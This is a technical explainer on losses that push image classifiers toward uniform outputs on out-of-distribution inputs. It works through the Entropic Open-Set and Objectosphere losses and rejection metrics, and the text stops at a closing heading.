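# Training losses that push classifiers toward uniform outputs on out-of-distribution inputs

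## Classifiers, unknown inputs and what a uniform output means

A classifier is a program, trained on labelled examples, that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Image classifiers are usually neural networks that output a probability for each class. These probabilities always sum to one, which is a problem when a classifier in use receives an input that belongs to none of the classes, because it must still divide the whole probability among them. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the labelled training data.

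One family of remedies trains the classifier on additional examples that belong to none of its classes. The developer adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, to push the output on those examples toward the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. The largest probability is then low, so a simple cut-off can reject the input.

The usual small example is a network that sorts handwritten digits into ten classes, 0 to 9, and is given a letter instead. It might classify a capital B as an 8 with a probability of 94%, whereas a uniform output would assign 10% to each digit.

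### From an image to ten probabilities

Such a network has two parts, a feature extractor and a classifier on top of it. The extractor turns the image into a feature vector F, a list of numbers that summarises it. In a digit network some of these numbers may respond to closed loops and others to vertical strokes, though nobody assigns the roles by hand. The last linear layer multiplies F by a matrix of weights W and adds a bias term b, which does not depend on the input:

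$$z = WF + b$$

The result is a set of C raw scores, the logits, one for each of the C known classes. The logit for the digit 8 is high when F points in the same direction as the weights for 8, and it grows further as F gets longer. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

During training, cross-entropy compares these probabilities with a target t:

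$$L = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} t_c \log p_c$$

For a labelled digit, the target is 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest, so the loss is minus the log of the probability on the right class. It is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5, and 0.01 when it is 0.99. It never quite reaches zero, so a wider gap between the right logit and the others always lowers it further. The loss is computed only on digits, so two networks can have the same loss and give entirely different outputs on the letter B.

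### When the output is uniform

Adding the same number k to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator of softmax by the same factor, e to the power k, which cancels. With three classes, the logits (0, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5) therefore both give probabilities of one third each. Only differences matter, as the ratio of any two probabilities shows:

$$\frac{p_c}{p_d} = e^{z_c - z_d}$$

The ratio is 1 exactly when the two logits are equal, so the output is uniform exactly when all the logits are equal, at whatever common level. Softmax discards that level. (The energy score, minus the log of the summed exponentials of the logits, keeps it.)

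Small differences between logits have large effects on softmax probabilities. Suppose a digit classifier is given an image of the letter B and outputs a logit of 5 for the digit 8 and 0 for the other nine digits. Softmax gives the 8 a probability of 94%. A logit of 2 would still give it 45%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute the rarity of uniform outputs on OOD inputs to the exponential in softmax. They trained a small three-layer network on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and tested it on other inputs. The largest class probability averaged 92% on letters from computer typefaces and 91% on random Gaussian noise. A logit about 4.6 higher than nine equal logits is enough to give a probability of 92%.

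A uniform output gives every known class the same probability, 1/C for C classes. This is the lowest value the largest probability can take, so any cut-off above 1/C rejects the input. A uniform output does not identify what the input is. A digit so smudged that it could be any of the ten might reasonably get the same output as a letter, and a user could not tell the two apart from the probabilities alone.

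### Known classes, background examples and unknown inputs

The out-of-distribution examples used to train with these losses cover only a small part of the inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) divides inputs into three groups. The known classes are the C classes that the network learns to recognise. Background examples are training inputs that belong to none of these classes; other papers call them negatives, known unknowns or auxiliary outliers. Unknown inputs appear only at test time and come from classes or sources absent from training. In one of the paper's experiments, the known classes are the ten digits, the background examples are Latin letters, and the unknown inputs are Devanagari characters.

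Whether an input counts as unknown depends on the training set. A Latin B is an unknown input for a network trained only on digits. If the network has also been trained to reject Latin letters, a new image of a B only tests whether it can reject new images of those letters, which is much easier than rejecting an unknown input.

The term OOD covers more than unseen classes. In *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) also include familiar objects with unfamiliar parts, such as a car with a large bullbar, and familiar objects in strange light or weather. It is doubtful that a classifier should reject some of these inputs, since they still belong to a known class, as does a digit written in odd ink. Losses that push toward uniform outputs mainly address inputs that belong to none of the known classes.

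The loss constrains the output only where there are training examples, so a network that gives uniform outputs on background examples may not do so on unknown inputs. Suppose a digit network is trained with Latin letters as background. It could reach a low loss by learning features peculiar to Latin letters and giving a uniform output when they appear. Devanagari characters may lack those features, and the network would then still classify them as digits. The network could also reach a low loss by responding strongly only to features that digits share, and it would then give a uniform output on Devanagari too. The training loss may be the same in both cases.

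The choice of background examples influences which of these happens. Dhamija and colleagues found that training a digit network with letters as background examples made it robust to photographs, but training it with photographs did not make it robust to letters. Photographs look so unlike digits that a crude cue is enough to separate them, and that cue doesn't help with letters. The problem persists with larger images. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022) reports that networks trained with background examples rejected new images of the background classes better than a plain network did, but lost most of that advantage on unseen classes. They kept some of it in the easiest setting, where the known classes were dogs and the unknown inputs were not animals.

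*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which predates most of this work, raises the more general doubt that adding OOD examples to the training set becomes intractable because there can be infinitely many of them. The training set does not have to cover everything outside the list if what the network learns from a sample carries over to the rest, but only tests on unknown inputs can establish whether it does.

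### Two older answers

The simplest approach is to reject an input if its largest class probability, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this as a baseline. It requires no change to the original training, no background examples and no second round of training. Rejecting inputs based on a network's outputs is a much older idea. In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, Denker and LeCun plotted the outputs of a digit network and found a "quite small" rejection region beside the confident regions for 0 and 1.

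Thresholding relies on unknown inputs scoring lower than known ones. They often do, but the two sets of scores can overlap heavily. When Dhamija and colleagues showed Devanagari characters to a network trained only on digits, it gave most of them a high probability of being some digit. A threshold strict enough to reject them also rejected most of the real digits.

The second answer gives the probability somewhere else to go. By the same authors' account, Matan, Kiang and colleagues (1990), in *Handwritten character recognition using neural network architectures*, added a constant α to the softmax calculation:

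$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{\alpha} + \sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

The constant acts as the logit of an extra output node that stands for "none of the above", and training never updates it. With this node, the class probabilities depend on how large the logits are as well as on the differences between them. With α = 0, the logits (0, 0, 0) give a quarter of the probability to each class and a quarter to the extra node. The logits (5, 5, 5) give each class 33.3% and the extra node 0.2%. During training, a digit whose logits all lie below α incurs a high loss, so the network has to produce large logits for real digits. An input that produces no large logits then loses probability to the extra node.

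A background class replaces this fixed node with an ordinary one. Output C+1 has its own weights, so its logit varies with the input, and training raises it on background examples. Object detectors have long used a background class because most regions of a photograph contain no object of interest. Background examples often outnumber those of any single known class, so Palechor and colleagues weight each class in inverse proportion to its size. With 6,000 images of each digit and 60,000 letters, a letter would count a tenth as much as a digit in the loss. At test time, they still threshold the largest probability among the known classes and ignore the extra output, because a low background probability does not imply a high probability for any particular known class.

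The main objection to this design, raised by Dhamija and colleagues, is that a background class forces the feature vectors of all unknown inputs into one region of feature space, even those of inputs that closely resemble a known class. The background output is the largest where its logit exceeds each of the other C logits. Each of these comparisons divides feature space along a flat boundary, so the background class occupies a single convex region. For the network to reject them, an O, which looks like a zero, a K, which looks like no digit, and every Devanagari character must all land in that region. In their two-dimensional example, most of the Devanagari characters did, but many others lay among the digits, some near the origin and some far out, where the digit probabilities were high.

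A deep network can map very different inputs to one region, so the objection is that this is difficult and unreliable, not that it is impossible. A uniform output also constrains the geometry, since equal logits impose a set of linear conditions on F. Its claimed advantage is that an O may keep some of its zero-like features as long as they are weak, so the network does not have to learn a separate description of everything that is not a digit.

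### Measuring rejection

Comparing these approaches requires measuring both how well the score separates known from unknown inputs and whether the accepted inputs get the right label. For example, two classifiers, A and B, could give identical MSP scores to twenty digits and ten letters but differ in how accurately they label the digits.

| MSP | Digits | Read correctly by A | Read correctly by B | Letters |
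|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

AUROC is the probability that a random known-class input scores higher than a random OOD input. There are 200 pairs of a digit and a letter here, and the digit scores higher in 179 of them, so the AUROC is 0.895. Random scores would give 0.5. (The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves.)

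FPR95 instead fixes the threshold at the value that accepts 95% of known-class inputs, and measures the share of OOD inputs accepted at that threshold. Here, a threshold of 0.70 accepts nineteen of the twenty digits, or 95%, and three of the ten letters, so FPR95 is 30%.

The correct classification rate (CCR) at a given false positive rate (FPR) is the share of known-class inputs that are both above the threshold and correctly classified. The threshold is set by the FPR, the share of unknown inputs that the user will tolerate above it. For an FPR of 10%, the threshold must admit only one of the ten letters. A threshold of 0.85, for example, does this and admits 16 of the 20 digits. Classifier A classifies 14 of them correctly, for a CCR of 0.70, and B classifies six correctly, for a CCR of 0.30. If the threshold is low enough to admit everything, the CCR equals the ordinary accuracy, 0.90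 for A and 0.50 for B.

Both classifiers have the same AUROC and FPR95 because neither measure uses the digits' class labels, so a user who looked at AUROC alone would have no reason to prefer A. For this reason, *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) "vigorously discourage[s]" AUROC as a measure for systems that must both classify and reject. Reporting accuracy as well helps only in part, because accuracy is calculated over all known inputs and doesn't measure how well the classifier does on the ones it accepts.

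AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.85 for their digit network against typeface letters, the same letters whose MSP averaged 92%. Both results are possible because real digits usually scored even higher, but a useful threshold must then lie in a narrow band near 1. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) criticise the standard measures for taking so little account of the threshold, and propose one that penalises poor separation between the scores. Measuring CCR at a low FPR reveals part of the problem. For the digits-only network that received Devanagari characters, CCR fell from 0.90 at an FPR of 10% to 0.08 at an FPR of 1%.

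*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) points out that CCR also has a limitation, because it does not depend on the share of known inputs that the system accepts. Classifier A, with a CCR of 0.70 at an FPR of 10%, missed six digits. Four fell below the threshold and two passed it with the wrong label, but the CCR would be the same if all six had been rejected. If a post office sends rejected envelopes to a human sorter, the two misread digits do more harm than the four rejected ones.

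## The cross-entropy-to-uniform loss, from the confidence loss to Entropic Open-Set

The simplest way to train a classifier toward uniform outputs is to keep the cross-entropy loss and change the target. A background example has no right class, so its target is 1/C for every class, and the loss becomes:

$$L_U = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log p_c$$

The letter B that received a logit of 5 for the digit 8 and 0 for the other nine digits has a loss of 4.56, whereas a uniform output would have a loss of 2.30. Nearly all of the 4.56 comes from the nine digits with low probabilities, because minus the log of a probability grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

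### Where the minimum lies

The log of a softmax probability is the logit minus the log of the summed exponentials, so the loss can also take this form:

$$L_U = \log\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j} - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} z_c$$

The first term, logsumexp, is a smooth approximation of the largest logit, and the second is the mean logit. The loss therefore measures roughly how much the largest logit exceeds the mean.

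To find the minimum, write m for the mean logit. The exponential function curves upward, so the average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), and the two are equal only if all the logits are equal. Hence:

$$\log\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j} = \log C + \log\left(\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}\right) \geq \log C + m$$

Subtracting m from both sides shows that the loss is at least log C. The loss equals log C only when all the logits are equal, which is exactly when the output is uniform.

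Some papers write the same loss as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With U as the uniform distribution:

$$KL(U \| p) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{C}\log\frac{1/C}{p_c} = L_U - \log C$$

The two versions differ by a constant, which has no effect on training. The KL version is slightly more convenient because its minimum is zero.

### The gradient

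The derivative of logsumexp with respect to the logit for class k is the probability of class k, and the derivative of the mean is 1/C. The gradient is therefore:

$$\frac{\partial L_U}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{C}$$

Gradient descent lowers the logit of every class whose probability exceeds 1/C and raises the others. The gradients with respect to the C logits sum to zero, so the loss does not directly change their mean.

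With three classes and logits (3, 1, −1), the probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The logsumexp of the logits is 3.14 and their mean is 1, so the loss is 2.14, compared with a minimum of 1.10. The gradient with respect to the logits is (0.53, −0.22, −0.32). A gradient descent step of size 1 on the logits would change them to (2.47, 1.22, −0.68), lowering the top probability to 0.75 and the loss to 1.75. In a real network, training updates the weights instead, which also affects the outputs on other inputs.

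For a labelled example, the gradient is the probability minus the target, so a background example acts like a labelled one whose target is spread evenly over all the classes. Suppose a handwritten circle in the training set is equally likely to be a zero or a background letter O. The combined loss is lowest when the output is the average of the two targets, which gives zero a probability of 0.55 and every other digit 0.05. If the training set had three times as many Os as zeros, the best probability for zero would fall to 0.325. Adding background examples, or giving them more weight, therefore lowers confidence on real digits that resemble them.

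### Maximising entropy instead

Shannon entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c$$

The entropy H(p) is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log C, at the uniform distribution. Minimising −H on background examples therefore has the same optimum as the uniform-target loss. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) shows that this is equivalent to minimising KL(p‖U), which equals log C − H(p), whereas the uniform-target loss minimises KL(U‖p).

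The direction matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(U‖p) weights every class equally, so a class with almost no probability contributes a large penalty. KL(p‖U) weights each class by its own probability, so that class hardly counts, and the whole penalty can never exceed log C. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, give the gradient of the entropy. With the sign reversed for minimisation, it is:

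$$\frac{\partial (-H)}{\partial z_k} = p_k\left(\log p_k + H\right)$$

When the network is confidently wrong, the top class has a log probability near zero and the entropy is also near zero, so the bracket almost vanishes. For the other classes the factor in front almost vanishes. The gradient on the top logit shows how quickly this happens with three classes:

| Logits | Top probability | Gradient of uniform-target loss | Gradient of −H |
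|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.576 | 0.243 | 0.244 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.787 | 0.454 | 0.335 |
| (5, 0, 0) | 0.987 | 0.653 | 0.066 |
| (10, 0, 0) | 0.9999 | 0.667 | 0.0009 |

The two losses behave almost the same for mild errors. At logits of (10, 0, 0), the uniform-target gradient is more than 700 times as large as the entropy gradient, so entropy maximisation has little effect on the background examples that most need correcting. This probably matters more when a developer adds background examples to a network that is already trained and confident. A new network usually starts with nearly equal logits, and either loss can keep them that way on background examples.

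Pereyra and colleagues compared the two KL directions experimentally, but on labelled examples and with the aim of reducing overfitting. They called their entropy term a "confidence penalty" and showed that the opposite direction corresponds to label smoothing, which mixes some of the uniform target into every label. On handwritten digits, the test error was 1.17% with the confidence penalty and 1.23% with label smoothing, a difference about as large as the reported uncertainty. These results are little evidence about background examples, because confidence is usually justified on a labelled digit but never on a letter.

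*Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) replaces KL divergence with total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities and 1/C. Its reason is that KL divergence is not a true distance, since it is not symmetric and does not satisfy the triangle inequality. But a training loss does not have to be a distance. It needs a minimum in the right place and a usable gradient on the way there, and total variation's gradient can be weak. At logits (10, 0, 0), half the summed absolute differences has a gradient of about 0.00009 on the top logit, a tenth of the entropy gradient.

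### Generated background examples

The uniform-target loss requires background examples, and it is not obvious where they should come from. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, trained a second network to generate them. Their "confidence loss" adds the KL term to ordinary cross-entropy, with a weight β:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\left[-\log p_y\right] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{background}}\left[KL(U \| p)\right]$$

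Here y is the correct class and each E denotes an average over examples.

Lee and colleagues first tried the loss on a toy problem with two classes of points in a square 100 units wide. When they scattered 100 background points over the whole square, the network remained confident in some areas near the known classes. When they instead drew the 100 points from a smaller square around the classes, 40 units wide, the network was confident only on the classes and gave uniform outputs everywhere else. They concluded that background examples close to the known classes are more efficient, because their effect might spread outward to the rest of the space.

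To produce such examples, Lee and colleagues adapted a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell these images from real ones. Normally the generator learns only to make images that the discriminator classifies as training data. They added the KL term to the generator's loss, which also trained it to make images on which the classifier's output was nearly uniform. The discriminator favors images that resemble the known classes, and the KL term favors images on which the classifier is not confident, so the generated images should end up near the edge of the known classes.

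Each training iteration updates the discriminator on a batch of real and generated images, then the generator, then the classifier on labelled images and newly generated ones. The classifier reduces the KL term by flattening its output on the generated images, and the generator reduces it by producing images on which the output is already flat. The paper argues that this procedure must converge because each step lowers the objective, but the discriminator's step raises it. GANs are also known for unstable training.

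The main experiments used a 13-layer convolutional network on two sets of known classes: CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and SVHN, which contains digits from house numbers. The unknown inputs included TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs from 200 classes, and LSUN, a collection of scenes. Lee and colleagues also trained networks with real background images, using SVHN as background for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10 as background for SVHN. Converted to FPR95, their results were:

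| Known classes | Unknown inputs | No background | Real background | Generated background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 86.4% | 90.1% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 86.0% | 89.5% | 60.9% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 51.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 53.7% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

The generator helped a lot on CIFAR-10, where house numbers were a poor choice of background. The network trained with them accepted only 0.2% of new house numbers, but it accepted more TinyImageNet and LSUN images than the plain network. On SVHN, photographs worked slightly better than generated images. The results therefore favour generated examples over a badly matched real dataset, but not over real examples in general. Classification accuracy changed by at most 1.25 percentage points in any of these networks.

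Lee and colleagues also compared the confidence loss with a background class, again with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and house numbers as background. At the threshold that accepted 95% of known images, the network with a background class rejected almost none of the TinyImageNet and LSUN images, while the network trained with the confidence loss rejected about 10%. They attributed this to overfitting to the background dataset. But the plain network rejected about 14%, so both methods did worse than the plain network, although the confidence loss did less badly.

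The gains are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, Lee and colleagues chose β, the batch size and the learning rate using 1,000 images held out from each out-of-distribution dataset. A developer who cannot anticipate the unknown inputs has no such images. Second, the plain CIFAR-10 network was a weak baseline, with 80% test accuracy. Pereyra and colleagues had reported about 93% on the same dataset with a stronger architecture. The plain network's AUROC against TinyImageNet was 0.40, so unknown images tended to score higher than known ones. The generator raised this to 0.72.

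### Why real images replaced the generator

In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) questioned both halves of the method. When the background points in their two-dimensional test were close to the known classes, the classifier was highly confident on many points far away, so the effect of the nearby points did not spread outward as Lee and colleagues had expected. A network with a background class rejected those points. When the background points covered the whole square, both methods worked and neither was clearly better.

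They also found a flaw in the evidence for the generator. In the original toy demonstration, Lee and colleagues had trained the classifier on background points before training the generator, so the classifier's outputs guided where the generator placed its samples. When Vernekar and colleagues trained the networks together from the start, the generated points were close to the known classes but covered only part of their boundary, even after much tuning. The generator can satisfy the KL term by repeatedly producing samples in one place where the classifier is uncertain. Lee and colleagues had tried an extra term that penalised similar samples. On CIFAR-10, this term reduced FPR95 for LSUN from 60.9% to 50.9% but raised it for house numbers from 74.6% to 86.8%, and they left the term optional.

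If a generator cannot cover a boundary in two dimensions, covering one in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image is likely to be harder. Large collections of real images avoid this problem because their variety does not depend on a generator. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) used the same uniform-target term with photographs collected from the web and compared them directly with generated images.

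They ran Lee and colleagues' published code with a different architecture and its default settings, and tested one network on all the unknown datasets instead of tuning a new one for each. Their FPR95 is the share of known images wrongly rejected when the threshold catches 95% of unknown ones, which reverses the usual definition. On CIFAR-10 it was 32.3% for the plain network and 37.3% with the generator. The network trained with the generator reached 11.8% after further training on real photographs. AUROC rose only from 0.881 to 0.896 with the generator, and then to 0.972 with the photographs.

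On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the generator barely changed the error rate (66.6% without it, 66.2% with it), and the photographs reduced it to 49.0%. The photographs came after the generator in both cases, so the experiment does not completely isolate their effect, but they probably account for most of the improvement because the generator had contributed so little. Hendrycks and colleagues did not run the comparison on larger images or text because the GANs could not generate them reliably.

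### The Entropic Open-Set loss

Dhamija and colleagues had also used real background examples in 2018, under the name Entropic Open-Set loss. For an input x, they defined it as:

$$J_E(x) = \begin{cases} -\log p_y & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to known class } y \\ -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c & \text{if } x \text{ is a background example} \end{cases}$$

The second line is the uniform-target loss, so on each background example it has the same gradient as the KL term in the confidence loss. Dhamija and colleagues do not cite Lee and colleagues, which suggests that the two groups arrived at it separately. The definition has no weight β, so the balance between known and background examples depends on how many of each the training set contains. The loss also needs no generator, and Dhamija and colleagues say that training with it is about as difficult as training with a background class.

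"Reducing Network Agnostophobia" justifies the uniform target on the grounds that if nothing is known about how an input relates to the classes, no class should get more probability than another. This is a reasonable default, though less obvious for a letter O, which resembles the digit 0 more than the other digits. In the paper's digit experiment, the loss raised the average entropy of the classifier's outputs on Devanagari characters from 0.32 to 1.98, against a maximum of 2.30.

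Their proof that equal probabilities minimise the loss is by contradiction and uses a series expansion of the logarithm. As written, it covers only outputs in which no class has more than twice the uniform probability. The argument from Jensen's inequality confirms their result for all outputs.

The name "Entropic Open-Set" has caused some confusion, because the loss is a cross-entropy and not the entropy of the output. Dhamija and colleagues note that the two are not identical, but software documentation often treats them as the same. The *Open-Set Recognition* guide for Ludwig, a toolkit for training neural networks, cites their paper but describes the loss on background examples as the sum of p log p, which is the negative entropy, −H. In the guide's example, with four known clusters of points and two background clusters, this version lowers the top probability on the background clusters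 from 0.741 to 0.273, close to the minimum of 0.25. Entropy maximisation can therefore work well on an easy problem, but its gradient is still weak on confident errors, a problem the 2018 definition avoids.

pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.entropy*, from a library of out-of-distribution detection methods, has the opposite mismatch. Its code computes the cross-entropy version correctly, but the accompanying description refers to maximising entropy and gives a formula that lacks the minus sign for background examples. A developer who minimised that formula as printed would make the network more confident on them.

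## The Objectosphere loss, which also shrinks features

The Entropic Open-Set loss flattens the class probabilities of a background example but does not directly limit the length of its feature vector. Even without this loss, that length can help distinguish unknown inputs from known ones. In a digit network trained with ordinary cross-entropy and no background examples, Dhamija and colleagues measured an average length of 94.9 for real digits (standard deviation 27.5) and 32.3 for Devanagari characters (standard deviation 18.5). The two groups overlapped, so length alone would not have been a reliable test.

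The difference probably arises because cross-entropy always falls as the gap between the right logit and the others widens, and a longer feature vector widens that gap. Training therefore lengthens the feature vectors of digits but does not directly lengthen those of patterns absent from the training set. The Objectosphere loss, the second loss in the same 2018 paper, increases this difference by pushing the feature vectors of background examples toward zero and those of known classes beyond a minimum length. The name refers to the outer region of feature space where the known classes should lie.

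### The added terms

For an input x with feature vector F, the loss is:

$$J_R(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \|F\|,\, 0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to a known class} \\ \|F\|^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a background example} \end{cases}$$

Here J_E is the Entropic Open-Set loss, ‖F‖ is the magnitude (Euclidean length) of the feature vector F, and ξ is the minimum magnitude for known classes. The loss penalizes a digit's feature vector only if it is shorter than ξ, but penalizes a letter's at any length above zero. λ weights both penalties against J_E.

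The gradients of the added terms with respect to F are:

$$-2\lambda\,(\xi - \|F\|)\,\frac{F}{\|F\|} \;\; \text{(known class, } 0 < \|F\| < \xi\text{)} \qquad\qquad 2\lambda F \;\; \text{}$$

Both gradients point along F, so these terms change only the length of the vector. Suppose that ξ is 10, λ is 0.01 and an image has the feature vector (3, 4), whose length is 5. The penalty is 0.25 whether the image is a digit or a letter, but the gradients are opposite. For a digit the gradient is (−0.06, −0.08), and a descent step of size 1 on the features would lengthen the vector to 5.1. For a letter it is (0.06, 0.08), and the same step would shorten the vector to 4.9. The gradient for a digit shrinks as the vector's length approaches ξ and is zero once it gets there. The gradient for a letter is largest when the vector is long, and long vectors usually produce the most confident outputs.

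The length of F affects the output because a last layer without bias terms only multiplies F by fixed weights, so halving F halves every logit. If the letter B has a logit of 5 for the digit 8 and 0 for the other nine digits, the 8 gets a probability of 94%. Halving the length of F lowers that logit to 2.5 and the probability to 58%, and reducing F to a tenth of its length lowers the probability to 15%. F still points in the same direction, so the network can keep the features that a B shares with an 8.

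The penalty on known classes also limits how far the network can lower its loss by rescaling alone. Without it, the network could halve all its feature vectors and double the weights of the last layer, which would leave every output the same but cut the penalty on background examples to a quarter. Because digits are penalized when their feature vectors are shorter than ξ, the network has to make the feature vectors of letters short relative to those of digits.

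### Equal logits without a zero vector

Dhamija and colleagues prove two theorems about networks whose last layer has no bias terms. In these networks, a zero feature vector (F = 0) makes all the logits zero, so every class gets a probability of 1/C. With a bias, F = 0 no longer guarantees this uniform output. By Theorem 1, F = 0 minimizes the Entropic Open-Set loss on a background example, and by Theorem 2, it is the only minimizer of the Objectosphere loss on such an example.

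The difference matters because the logits can be equal even when F is not zero. Requiring ten logits to be equal gives nine linear equations in the components of F. A vector of 1,024 features therefore has at least 1,015 independent directions that leave the logits equal. It can grow along any of them while the Entropic Open-Set loss stays at its minimum, so that loss does not limit its length. With only two features, there are nine equations for two unknowns, and F = 0 is generally the only solution.

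In a network with three features and three classes, where each logit equals one of the features, the feature vector (10, 10, 10) gives a uniform output even though its length is 17.3. The Objectosphere loss adds a penalty of 300λ for this vector, and the penalty is zero only at the origin. The published proof of Theorem 2 covers only vectors whose logits are all zero, so it omits this example. The theorem still holds, because J_E is never below log C and λ‖F‖² is zero only when F is zero.

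Dhamija and colleagues prefer the zero vector because a small perturbation away from the equal-logit directions could quickly make the output less uniform. Whether a shorter vector helps depends on the kind of perturbation. Adding 2 to the first feature of either (10, 10, 10) or (0, 0, 0) gives the first class a probability of 79%, because only the differences between logits count. A shorter vector does help when the change is proportional to the vector's length. Strengthening the first feature by 20% turns (10, 10, 10) into (12, 10, 10), which again gives the first class 79%, but it turns (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) into (0.12, 0.1, 0.1), which gives it 34%. Unknown inputs plausibly cause proportional changes by activating the same features in a different mixture, but the paper does not test this.

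### The digit experiments

The first experiments used LeNet++, a small network with only two features, which makes its feature space easy to plot. It learned the ten MNIST digits, with handwritten Latin letters from the NIST collection as background examples. The averages on test images, with entropy at most 2.30, were:

| Loss | Entropy, digits | Entropy, Devanagari | Magnitude, digits | Magnitude, Devanagari |
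|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no background | 0.015 | 0.318 | 94.90 | 32.27 |
| Entropic Open-Set | 0.050 | 1.984 | 50.14 | 1.50 |
| Objectosphere | 0.056 | 2.031 | 76.80 | 2.19 |

Most of the change in relative feature length comes from the Entropic Open-Set loss, which shortens the Devanagari vectors to 1.50 even though it contains no term for length. The Objectosphere loss leaves them slightly longer, at 2.19, and lengthens the digit vectors too. Dhamija and colleagues say it gives the greatest separation, which is true of the absolute gap in magnitude. But the ratio is more informative, because a network can multiply all its features by a constant and divide its weights by the same constant without changing its outputs. Digit vectors are about 33 times as long as Devanagari vectors under the Entropic Open-Set loss and 35 times as long under Objectosphere, compared with three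 times under plain cross-entropy.

Three sets of unknown inputs followed: 10,032 Devanagari characters, 18,724 images from NotMNIST and 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. NotMNIST contains the letters A to J in computer typefaces, so its images are new to the network but its classes also occur among the handwritten background letters. The correct classification rate (CCR) at four false positive rates (FPR) was:

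| Unknown inputs | Method | 0.01% FPR | 0.1% FPR | 1% FPR | 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | Cross-entropy | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.078 | 0.901 |
| | Background class | 0.000 | 0.440 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| | Entropic Open-Set | 0.714 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.979 |
| | Objectosphere | 0.735 | 0.911 | 0.966 | 0.979 |
| NotMNIST | Cross-entropy | 0.000 | 0.340 | 0.495 | 0.829 |
| | Background class | 0.381 | 0.718 | 0.907 | 0.962 |
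| | Entropic Open-Set | 0.420 | 0.858 | 0.952 | 0.978 |
| | Objectosphere | 0.512 | 0.897 | 0.956 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 0.768 | 0.862 | 0.929 | 0.964 |
| | Background class | 0.823 | 0.955 | 0.973 | 0.973 |
| | Entropic Open-Set | 0.973 | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| | Objectosphere | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.979 | 0.979 |

Both new losses outperform the background class trained on the same letters, by a wide margin on the Devanagari characters at low false positive rates. The two losses differ only slightly, with Objectosphere ahead on Devanagari and Entropic Open-Set slightly ahead on photographs. The 0.01% column depends on very few images, since that rate allows only one false positive among the Devanagari characters.

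Dhamija and colleagues report that with some random initialisations the Entropic Open-Set loss did as well as Objectosphere or better, and they suggest that the narrow feature space may be responsible. The count of directions may explain why, though this is an inference and not a result from the paper. With two features, equal logits already force F close to zero, so the added penalty on background examples has little further effect. The starting weights matter enough here that the developers published them. According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the released code covers only the MNIST experiments, includes the initial networks, trains for 70 epochs and keeps the version with the lowest validation loss.

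"Reducing Network Agnostophobia" (2018) also reports large gains over OpenMax and over an ensemble of networks trained on digits and adversarial examples. OpenMax fits statistical models to a network's features after training and uses no background examples, so some of the gain over it may come from the letters used as background examples, not from the form of the loss.

### CIFAR-10 and the scaled score

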